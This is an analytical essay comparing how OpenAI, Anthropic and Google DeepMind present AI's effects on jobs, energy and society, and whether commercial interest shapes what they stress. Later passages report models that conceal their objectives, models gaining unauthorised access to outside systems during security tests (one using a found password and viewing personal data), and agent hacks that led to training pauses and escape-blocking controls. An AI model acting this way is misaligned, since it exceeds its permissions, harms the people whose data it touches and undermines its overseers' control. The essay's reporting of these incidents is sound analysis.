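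In the paper's extreme scenario, AI adds almost $11 trillion to the economy and workers as a group get practically none of it. Some workers would do much worse than that total suggests. Knowledge workers would fall from 62.2% of the labour force to 48.7%. Some would become electricians or nurses, but 8.3% of the labour force would still be looking for a way to switch occupations.

The model leaves out robots, which could make workers worse off, and government responses, which could make them better off. Many workers also own shares or have pensions, so the two groups overlap more than the table shows. Anthropic's own figures still suggest that faster growth alone would not deliver the shared gains that OpenAI promises.

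### Missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main finding, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

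Employers are mostly cutting back on hiring rather than dismissing people, which is the first effect one would expect if AI were taking over junior work. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

This fits Amodei's forecast, but it doesn't show that AI caused the gap. The researchers name two other possible causes: higher interest rates, which discourage companies from expanding, and heavy overhiring at many companies during the pandemic. The timing also counts against AI as the cause, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, when models were too weak to replace many office workers. As late as January 2026, Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

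The size of the gap depends on which jobs are counted and which trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon counts a group of white-collar industries and gets twice the number. Levanon argues that the gap has widened when it should have narrowed as the economy settled down, and that these industries have kept producing more without hiring. This is evidence that AI is a cause, but a company that hired too many people in 2021 could also grow for several years without adding staff.

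*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the main partners of RAISE US. The report's estimate, which is the best known, is therefore not entirely independent of the companies whose effects it is meant to measure, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's data on where people actually use Claude. In the occupations that used it most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers did worse, while top earners showed no significant change. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or nearly $5,000 each.

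The two findings could both be true, because Edlich and Slok compare occupations with one another and their data end in 2025. If AI reduced hiring in every office job at once, their method might miss much of the decline. Still, their results make it harder to read the missing jobs as simple proof of displacement.

Forecasts for the longer term are more hopeful. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has its own reasons for optimism, though the report does not describe an easy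 transition.

The period Amodei gave runs until 2030, so evidence from late 2026 can't refute his prediction. A fall of a few per cent in the share of entry-level advertisements is also far smaller than the loss of half the jobs. If interest rates fall over the next few years and companies still don't hire graduates, the other explanations will look much weaker.

### Electricity and water

The companies disagree most openly about the environment. Gabriel and colleagues devote a chapter to it. Amodei mentions water twice, both times to say the public is wrong to worry about it. He calls AI's water use "not significant" but gives no figures.

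The chapter separates the environmental effects of running AI from those of using it. Running it takes electricity, and making the chips takes water, minerals and hazardous chemicals. Using it can help or harm the climate, for example by improving forecasts of wind power or by making oil wells more productive. The authors expected the use of assistants to make only a moderate difference in the near term. The chapter concentrates on carbon and mentions water only briefly.

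Estimates of the carbon dioxide released by AI models vary widely. Training GPT-3 released about 552 tonnes, as much as 550 return flights between New York and San Francisco. Running BLOOM, an open model, released 340 kilograms over 230,000 queries, or about 1.5 grams each. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to Gemini released 0.03 grams, about one-fiftieth as much. Part of that difference is real progress, but BLOOM also had few users and used energy during its long idle periods.

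Google estimated that each prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Two months earlier, Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres. Epoch AI, an independent research group, had estimated roughly 0.3 watt-hours. About ten such queries use as much electricity as a 10-watt light bulb does in 20 minutes.

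ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At Altman's per-prompt rates, they would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and 800,000 litres of water a day, a third of an Olympic swimming pool. That is very little for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it supports Amodei's view of water use.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Google's own data centres used about 31 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly twice as much as in 2020. AI accounts for only part of these totals, but the per-prompt figures exclude the training of models and cover short text conversations, not agents that work for hours. If an agent needed as much computing as 10,000 prompts to finish a task, it would use over 3 kilowatt-hours,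 about as much as a tumble dryer uses for one load.

Gabriel and colleagues hoped that greater efficiency would contain the growth in energy use. Much of their evidence came from Google's own engineers, who thought better models, chips and data centres could together cut energy use a hundredfold. Prompts did come to use less energy, but Google's total electricity use kept rising. Gabriel and colleagues had warned of this possibility, known as Jevons' paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its use so much that total consumption grows. Amodei uses the same paradox to explain why farmers' wages rose as machines improved, but doesn't apply it to electricity.

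Amodei is probably right about the global total for water use, but he is wrong to treat the matter as settled. Google's figure for the water used per prompt covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. The effects are also local, so a large data centre in a dry county can be a real problem for its neighbours even if the industry uses little water worldwide. OpenAI takes these complaints more seriously than Amodei does. It promises to pay its own way so that its data centres don't raise electricity prices, and it supports laws that make companies disclose their water and power use, with exceptions for trade secrets.

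### What the essays leave out

Amodei and OpenAI discuss several of the risks to society that the MIT checklist lists in its entry for the study by Gabriel and colleagues, including lost jobs, inequality and disinformation. They say much less about assistants that fail to cooperate, people losing touch with one another, or an assistant that misinforms its user by adapting to them too well. Readers can't tell from the entry which risks the study neglected, so five other possible omissions are worth checking.

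The study's chapter on access covers bias thoroughly. OpenAI listed "how to combat bias" among its questions for society in 2023, but Altman and Pachocki don't mention it. Bias should matter to their plan, because a personal AGI that understands some people better than others would not empower everyone equally.

The three companies' publications hardly mention copyright. In its policy agenda, OpenAI writes about empowering artists and protecting people's voices and likenesses, but not about paying the writers and artists whose work it uses for training. Neither Amodei's section on the economy nor Gabriel and colleagues' chapter on it raises the issue. Yet in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If AI companies could one day earn trillions from what models learned from other people's work, it is odd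 to leave those people out of a discussion about sharing the wealth.

Gabriel and colleagues write that large models may create millions of jobs labelling data and grading models' answers, that critics object to the low pay and insecurity of this work, and that AI laboratories now have recommended standards, including a living wage. They don't say whether Google meets these standards. OpenAI's two documents don't mention these workers. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) counts data annotators among 1.3 million new roles that AI has created, so the quality of these jobs matters considerably.

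The companies' publications give little attention to liability, the question of who pays when an assistant causes harm. In their chapter on access, Gabriel and colleagues say that assistants raise risks "with respect to liability and consent", but the chapter does not explain the liability risks. OpenAI supports holding developers accountable for breaking safety rules, which is different from compensating someone whose assistant lost their savings. Amodei came closer to addressing liability in November 2026, when he opposed letting companies avoid lawsuits by complying with a federal law.

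The most important omission is the developers' market power. The study's economic chapter excludes competition "for reasons of scope". Google was then awaiting judgment in a US antitrust case about its search engine, and it lost the case four months later. The alignment chapter recognises that an assistant could favour its maker at society's expense, but the economic chapter doesn't follow this up. OpenAI repeatedly warns against concentrated power in both of its June documents but doesn't mention competition law in either.

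Amodei worries about the wealth of AI companies, but his calculation takes for granted a low price that competition would have to maintain. If the same company had so few rivals that it could charge 80% of the cost of human workers, it would earn $12 trillion a year instead of $3 trillion, and its customers would save only $3 trillion. Workers would lose the same amount at either price. Amodei's remedies would tax the company or ask its owners to give money away, but none would stop it from charging the higher price.

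## Whether commercial interest explains what the companies stress

All three companies would gain if readers gave little thought to limiting their market power, and their main publications hardly mention competition law. Some critics see this as part of a pattern in which each company's commercial interests determine which benefits and dangers it discusses. But their explanations of how this happens differ, and some contradict each other.

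### Who accuses the companies of what

The simplest charge is that the companies stress benefits because doing so is good for business. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, a thousand-word essay published a few weeks earlier. Neither chief executive mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Both describe a future of health and prosperity that depends on powerful AI, which implies that the companies building it are indispensable. Altman gives lost jobs one paragraph and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Barkett thinks that people who run such companies tend to write this way, and doesn't accuse either man of bad faith.

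Others think that warning of danger also helps sell AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both make AI seem far more powerful than it is. A company that warns its model could help someone overthrow a government also tells customers that the model is very capable.

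Warnings might also lead to laws that favour the companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused large AI developers of using fear of extinction to obtain rules that would hold back open models, which anyone can download and run. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. The accusers had interests of their own, since Meta was giving its models away and both Ng and Sacks had invested in technology start-ups. Frazier (2026) takes a milder view in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. He thinks policymakers should listen to Amodei but remember that he has "skin in the game".

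Critics usually accuse Google DeepMind of using ethics research to gain respectability. Scholars such as Elettra Bietti and Ben Green have written about "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation and carries on as before. Critics already had a reason to be suspicious of Google because Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, and Gebru said Google had fired her.

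Finally, a company can pass responsibility to others. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes the worry that platforms draw researchers' attention to users' choices and away from how the platforms work. An AI company could similarly teach people not to rely on its assistant instead of changing the assistant. It could also call for a law and continue at full speed until one passes. Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before selling shares. He concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

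Together, these charges cover almost anything a company could publish. Critics can dismiss praise of AI as advertising, warnings about AI as boasting or lobbying, and careful studies as attempts to improve the company's reputation. A critic who accepts all of these charges can't be proved wrong by anything a company publishes, so each charge needs its own test.

### What warnings cost

Anthropic's defenders can reply that warnings are an odd way to attract customers, since airlines don't advertise the ways their planes might crash. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The fact that Sacks made his accusation is also some evidence against it, because a company that wants favourable rules needs officials to like it, and Anthropic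 had annoyed the White House's main official for AI.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus do not seem to have deterred investors. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings may have kept some customers away, but nobody seems to have measured this.

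A second reply is that Altman and Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI before they had anything to sell, so they did not invent those dangers to promote a product. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, while working at Google. But investors could still have preferred founders who believed that AI would be enormously powerful, because that belief makes a company sound valuable whether or not the founder is sincere. People can also keep a belief and talk about it less, and by February 2025 Altman was calling AGI, in one sense, "just another tool".

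The usual answer to the charge of regulatory capture is that the laws in question exempt small companies. Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Frazier says apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's June 2026 proposal also has a threshold, based on computing power. But Frazier adds that start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them in practice.

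A growing company also has to consider the cost of complying once its revenue reaches $500 million and it is no longer exempt. If obeying a law costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached the threshold, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion, about the size of OpenAI. A law can therefore exempt the smallest companies and still favour the largest over those in the middle.

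A law requiring outside evaluators would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which has already promised to admit such evaluators. This fits the charge of regulatory capture quite well. But Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models fits it badly, because Anthropic makes some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies at risk of having one blocked.

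### What the authors say about their own incentives

In *Anthropic*, a note from April 2023, Matuschak complained that *Core views on AI safety* never discusses anyone's incentives. Matuschak argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to go faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. The complaint is almost right, but Anthropic did mention races between companies. It described them as a danger for the industry in general, while Matuschak wanted to know what would protect Anthropic from that danger.

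OpenAI had given a partial answer a month earlier with its cap on shareholder returns, which it later dropped. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape" and used this as an argument for an international organisation. They don't say which of OpenAI's own decisions these incentives have affected, and their plan doesn't mention advertising or the share offering.

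Gabriel and colleagues discuss incentives in the most detail, but they mostly write about developers in general, so readers have to apply the argument to Google themselves.

Amodei is the most open about his own position. He worries about sounding like a propagandist, and he includes AI companies in his list of those who might seize power. Barkett calls the worry about propaganda a "self-exemption move", in which a writer names a fault, distances himself from it and then commits it at length. For example, Amodei objects to AI leaders who sound like prophets and then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan.

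Barkett judges such admissions by whether they narrow the claims that follow, which is a good test. The preface to *Machines of Loving Grace* does not do this, but Amodei's later discussion of what will hold AI back, such as missing data and human institutions, does narrow his predictions. Barkett accepts that this discussion is a real analytical effort, but thinks its function is to make the optimism look like the result of calculation. If careful reasoning counts as another persuasive technique, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written to pass the test.

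### Comparing emphasis with revenue

If commercial interest explains what the companies stress, each should play down the harms closest to its own revenue.

| Company | Main sources of revenue | What it might want to play down | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising, above all in search | Manipulation, loss of privacy, biased recommendations, market power | The 2024 study analyses manipulation, privacy and biased recommendations but leaves out competition |
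| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, sales to other firms, advertising | Emotional dependence, loss of privacy, the influence of advertisers | The two essays hardly mention these, but OpenAI has published figures on dependence elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Sales to businesses | Job losses, mistakes at work | Amodei writes at length about job losses |

Google is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Alphabet earned more than three-quarters of its revenue from online advertising in 2024. If it mainly wanted to protect that revenue, it would probably not have let its researchers warn that an assistant could favour airlines that had paid for preferential treatment. The study also covers bias and has a chapter on the environment, both subjects of the paper that led to Gebru's departure. This is weaker evidence against the respectability charge, because analysing hypothetical assistants does little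 harm to a company as long as nobody has to change a product.

Anthropic also fits the prediction poorly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Amodei predicts unemployment, although one might expect a company whose customers buy AI partly to save on wages to be tactful about it. He denies that he wants to be a "prophet of doom" and says he wants people to have time to adapt. But employers might hear a sales pitch in the claim that AI will soon do half of all junior office work, so the emphasis on jobs is weak evidence either way.

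Emotional dependence is a better test of whether commercial interest explains what a company stresses. Companionship makes up very little of how people use Claude, so Anthropic could embarrass OpenAI by writing about dependence at length, with almost no harm to its own business. Amodei gives it only a few sentences. He seems to find it less important than catastrophe, as one would expect if he meant what he wrote.

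OpenAI fits the prediction best, particularly on advertising. Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. Around the same time, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertisements, which is easier to promise for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Google already shows advertisements alongside AI-written answers in search.

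Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising changes which users are profitable. Someone who pays a flat subscription and talks to ChatGPT for three hours a day uses a lot of computing power and brings in nothing extra, unless the habit keeps them from cancelling. If the same person uses a free version with advertisements, OpenAI can show them more advertisements with each extra hour. OpenAI would then have more reason to encourage the kind of attachment that Gabriel and colleagues warned about. Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a personal AGI, and most people can't afford a subscription, so advertising is an obvious way to pay for it. Commercial interest explains this omission more naturally than any other, although a plan of 1,300 words leaves out much else.

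### The plan and the share offering

OpenAI published that plan on 8 June 2026, the day it announced its share filing, and Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports the two together. In the plan, Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI began with research, then became a product company, and is now entering a third phase in which the main question is how to make AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful, and easy enough" for everyone. This could be read both as a promise to citizens and as a plan for growth aimed at investors.

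The shared date is probably not a coincidence. June 2026 had 22 weekdays, so two unrelated weekday announcements that month would have had about a 5% chance of falling on the same day. It is less clear which announcement determined the date. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it expected the filing to leak and was "just announcing it". *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) adds that the company had not decided when to list. OpenAI may have had the plan ready and brought the filing forward, or it may have wanted good news to accompany the filing. The plan does not mention the offering, but this shows little, because American securities law restricts how a company may promote shares it is preparing to sell.

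Whether the offering changed what OpenAI wrote matters more than the date. Altman had already argued for wide access and stronger public defences in April, so the plan's main themes were not new. Between August and November, OpenAI expressed much more worry in its publications, although it still intended to list its shares.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it also prepared to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June. Between then and the listing in November, Amodei went from asking for mandatory testing to calling for a slowdown, although he should have become more optimistic if preparing to sell shares had that effect on AI companies. OpenAI's June plan should have been more alarming if the preparation led companies to exaggerate the danger in order to sound powerful. A critic who attributes both companies' positions to commercial interest therefore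 needs a different explanation for each.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company may have to compensate investors who lose money because its prospectus left out an important risk, but it faces no such penalty for leaving one out of an essay. If Anthropic leaves dangers out of its essays for commercial reasons, those dangers should appear in its prospectus.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words for Meta, but Meta listed in 2012, and prospectuses have grown longer since. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious catastrophic risk, used 50,400. The section's length is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's candour than its contents are.

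Most of the large dangers appear in both the prospectus and the essays. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", misuse in biology, surveillance states and the concentration of wealth. It also described several problems that matter to a shareholder:

- Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from inside.
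- Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.
- A catastrophe could be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover.
- The dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons could do serious harm to the company's reputation, however the courts decide.

Mills also reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

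This is fairly good evidence that Amodei's warnings aren't just advertising, since a company does not usually let its lawyers repeat an advertising slogan in a statement it could be sued over. It is not conclusive, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk so that the company can say it gave warning if something terrible happens.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He finds only brief mentions of existential risk in it and says Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible, while hiding how much it would pay for safety. Nolan and Mills describe the warnings as some of the wildest any company has given investors. Both views can be right, because Nolan and Mills compare the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity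 at between 10% and 25%. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic wrote less about danger for investors than for the public, though one would expect it to write more if danger were its best selling point.

The prospectus is also much franker about competition. Anthropic admits that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may improve faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz goes further and reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants a law to limit. Amodei could consistently hold both positions, since a company may have to keep up with its competitors until a law restrains them all. But someone who read only the essays would not learn how much of Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement.

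The prospectus neglects users, as the essays do. Chakravorti found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from sources such as court cases and investigations. It includes a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material. He thinks Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, should publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms like these. Securities law doesn't require one, because it protects investors. A harm to users that never leads to a lawsuit or a lost sale may therefore be missing from both the essays and the prospectus.

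OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, but Alphabet's annual reports allow a rough comparison for Google. The report for 2023, published a few months before the study by Gabriel and colleagues, lists harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, loss of privacy and intellectual property infringement among the risks of generative AI. The study covers most of these thoroughly but says very little about intellectual property, perhaps the risk most likely to lead to an expensive lawsuit. Alphabet's report doesn't warn shareholders about human extinction, which the study also discusses only briefly.

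### Counting papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much larger sample to test the influence of business. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a share of it. They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "misinformation" or "addictive", which are connected with risks that appear after an AI system is released.

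About 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks. Dividing their counts for each risk by the total number of papers complicates that conclusion.

| Subject | Companies (of 1,527 papers) | Universities (of 3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
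| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing, hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without those two topics, and ignoring the few papers that count under two headings, the figures are 3.5% for the companies and 3.2% for the universities. Compared with universities, the companies publish especially heavily on accuracy, perhaps because customers complain about wrong answers. They have the strongest commercial reason to avoid research on flattery and addiction, but they and the universities published about the same small proportion of it. None of that research covered addiction to AI or relationships with it.

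These numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. The data also end before OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their work on emotional use. A company may study a problem and keep the results to itself, so the count doesn't measure what companies knew. Strauss and colleagues blame money in part, but they also think a belief in existential risk has drawn researchers towards the model itself and away from how people use it.

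Universities may also be a poor comparison because technology companies control the data that outside scientists need and pay for much of their work, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that 49% of the papers it examined had ties to industry, which were especially common in work on why users share misinformation and rare in work on how platforms operate. It does not claim that the money caused this pattern. If something similar happens in AI, company and university researchers could neglect the same subjects for the same commercial reason, and comparing them would not reveal it.

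*Unmitigated?* (2026) allows another comparison, with companies that buy AI. It covers how the world's largest companies, most of which don't develop assistants, respond to AI risks. Of the top 100, 49% responded in some way to discrimination, but only 9% to overreliance and unsafe use, and 2% to the risks of many AI systems interacting. Many countries have laws against discrimination, but few have any against overreliance on assistants. The essays' neglect of users thus resembles a more general neglect of risks that are hard to sue over.

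### Belief, discipline and genre

The same differences could also arise because the authors believe what they write, because their training taught them to notice particular problems, or because they are following the conventions of the kind of document they are writing.

The type of publication explains a good deal of what a company stresses. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched OpenAI's publications from 2015 to mid-2025 for "ethics" and related words. These appeared in 16 of 424 articles on its website (3.8%), but in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%), which are written for academics. In 2024, the website articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. Two of the three research papers that used the ethics terms most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

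Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics washing. The term seems odd for a company that hardly uses the word "ethics", though the researchers argue that "safety" now serves the same purpose. Counting words also misses articles that discuss an ethical problem in other terms. For example, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT became too flattering is about ethics whether or not it uses the word.

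A fairer test is to compare Google DeepMind's study with an OpenAI paper of the same kind, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues. The paper covers AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and divides responsibility among the developer of a model, the company that builds a product with it, and the user. Its practices include asking for approval before important actions and making sure somebody can always shut a system down. It also discusses lost jobs, unequal adoption, and what might happen if many agents fail in the same way at once.

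This is much closer to the work of Gabriel and colleagues than to OpenAI's essays. Someone who read only *Planning for AGI and beyond* might think OpenAI had not considered risks such as unequal adoption and simultaneous failure. The paper still has no section on emotional attachment or the environment, but it is less than a tenth as long as the 2024 study, and OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o has a section on emotional reliance. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew about that risk almost two years before Altman and Pachocki published their plan, which leaves it out.

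Comparing essays with essays is harder, because Google DeepMind has published hardly any. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analysed 14 texts by technology executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai, but found no eligible text by Demis Hassabis. The difference in emphasis disappeared when all three chief executives used the same format. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

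The authors' disciplines matter too, and Google DeepMind's papers are the best evidence. The 2024 study, which a philosopher led, was mostly about users and society, while the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, who work on technical safety, was mostly about misuse and misalignment. Google's revenue still came mainly from advertising, so how the company earns its money can't easily explain why its two longest publications on the subject stress such different dangers. Discipline and genre can both explain the difference, but these two papers can't separate their effects, because technical safety researchers tend to write technical safety papers.

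Sincere belief is the hardest explanation to test from published texts. The edits to OpenAI's 2023 draft are weak evidence because several reviewers could have asked for them. What a company gives up for its stated beliefs would be better evidence. Warnings from people with no product to sell are also more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, has issued similar warnings. If warnings about extinction were mainly advertising, these two would have little reason to give them. Hinton's case also suggests that working for a large AI company can make people say less about danger.

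Much of the remaining evidence fits every explanation. Amodei's warnings could come from worry, from a physicist's habit of thinking about extreme cases, or from a chief executive's wish to make his models sound powerful. The 2024 study may have excluded competition because Google's lawyers were cautious, or for the reason its authors give, to keep an already enormous document manageable. OpenAI may have left attachment out of its June 2026 plan because of its business or because the plan is short. OpenAI's prospectus, when it appears, should give a better idea, because the company will have to explain to investors how it expects to make money from people who use ChatGPT for free, and whether it earns more when they stay longer.

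## Whether stated concerns have changed what the companies do

A company can publish a warning about AI for almost nothing, but delaying a product or turning down a contract costs money. A company's actions are therefore better evidence of its beliefs than its essays are, as long as a company without those beliefs would probably have acted differently.

An action is stronger evidence that a company means its warnings if the company gave up more and gained less by taking it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company would delay a risky model 60% of the time. If an insincere company would delay 30% of the time because delays look good, seeing a delay should raise the reader's estimate to 67%. If a delay meant giving up so much that an insincere company would accept it only 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to 92%.

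### OpenAI's safeguards of 2023

OpenAI's 2023 essay described arrangements meant to hold even if the company's leaders were tempted to move too fast. OpenAI capped investors' returns, and its nonprofit could override commercial interests and cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. OpenAI also thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said it would write more about this later that year.

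In 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion.

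The restructuring probably makes the Foundation richer in most futures, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. But the caps were meant for a future in which OpenAI became valuable enough for investors to reach them, and in that future most of the extra money will now go to other shareholders instead of the Foundation. The Foundation can claim more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up part of the difference. OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to restructure, since SoftBank had made billions of dollars of its investment conditional on it.

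In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would own shares in the company but lose control of it. OpenAI dropped the plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

This control may have little effect in practice. The nonprofit's board used it in November 2023 to dismiss Altman for not being candid with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The dispute wasn't over a dangerous model, so it doesn't directly test whether the board could stop a profitable release. But a board that tried to would face the same staff, whose shares are now worth far more.

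OpenAI has kept its promise of audits somewhat better. Outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, have tested several OpenAI models before release. However, OpenAI decided whom to invite and for how long, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had given some testers only days. A conventional auditor would not need an invitation and would also check whether the company had followed its own rules.

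### Pauses, a shelved model and three dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK institute. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

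Both companies also changed how they work. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Both asked METR to review what had happened. That review is closer to the audits described in the 2023 essay than most of OpenAI's earlier arrangements were.

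The pauses are only moderate evidence of concern, because they came after the incidents. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm's computers would want to pause and investigate even if it cared only about lawsuits. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and as Nolan notes, they seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

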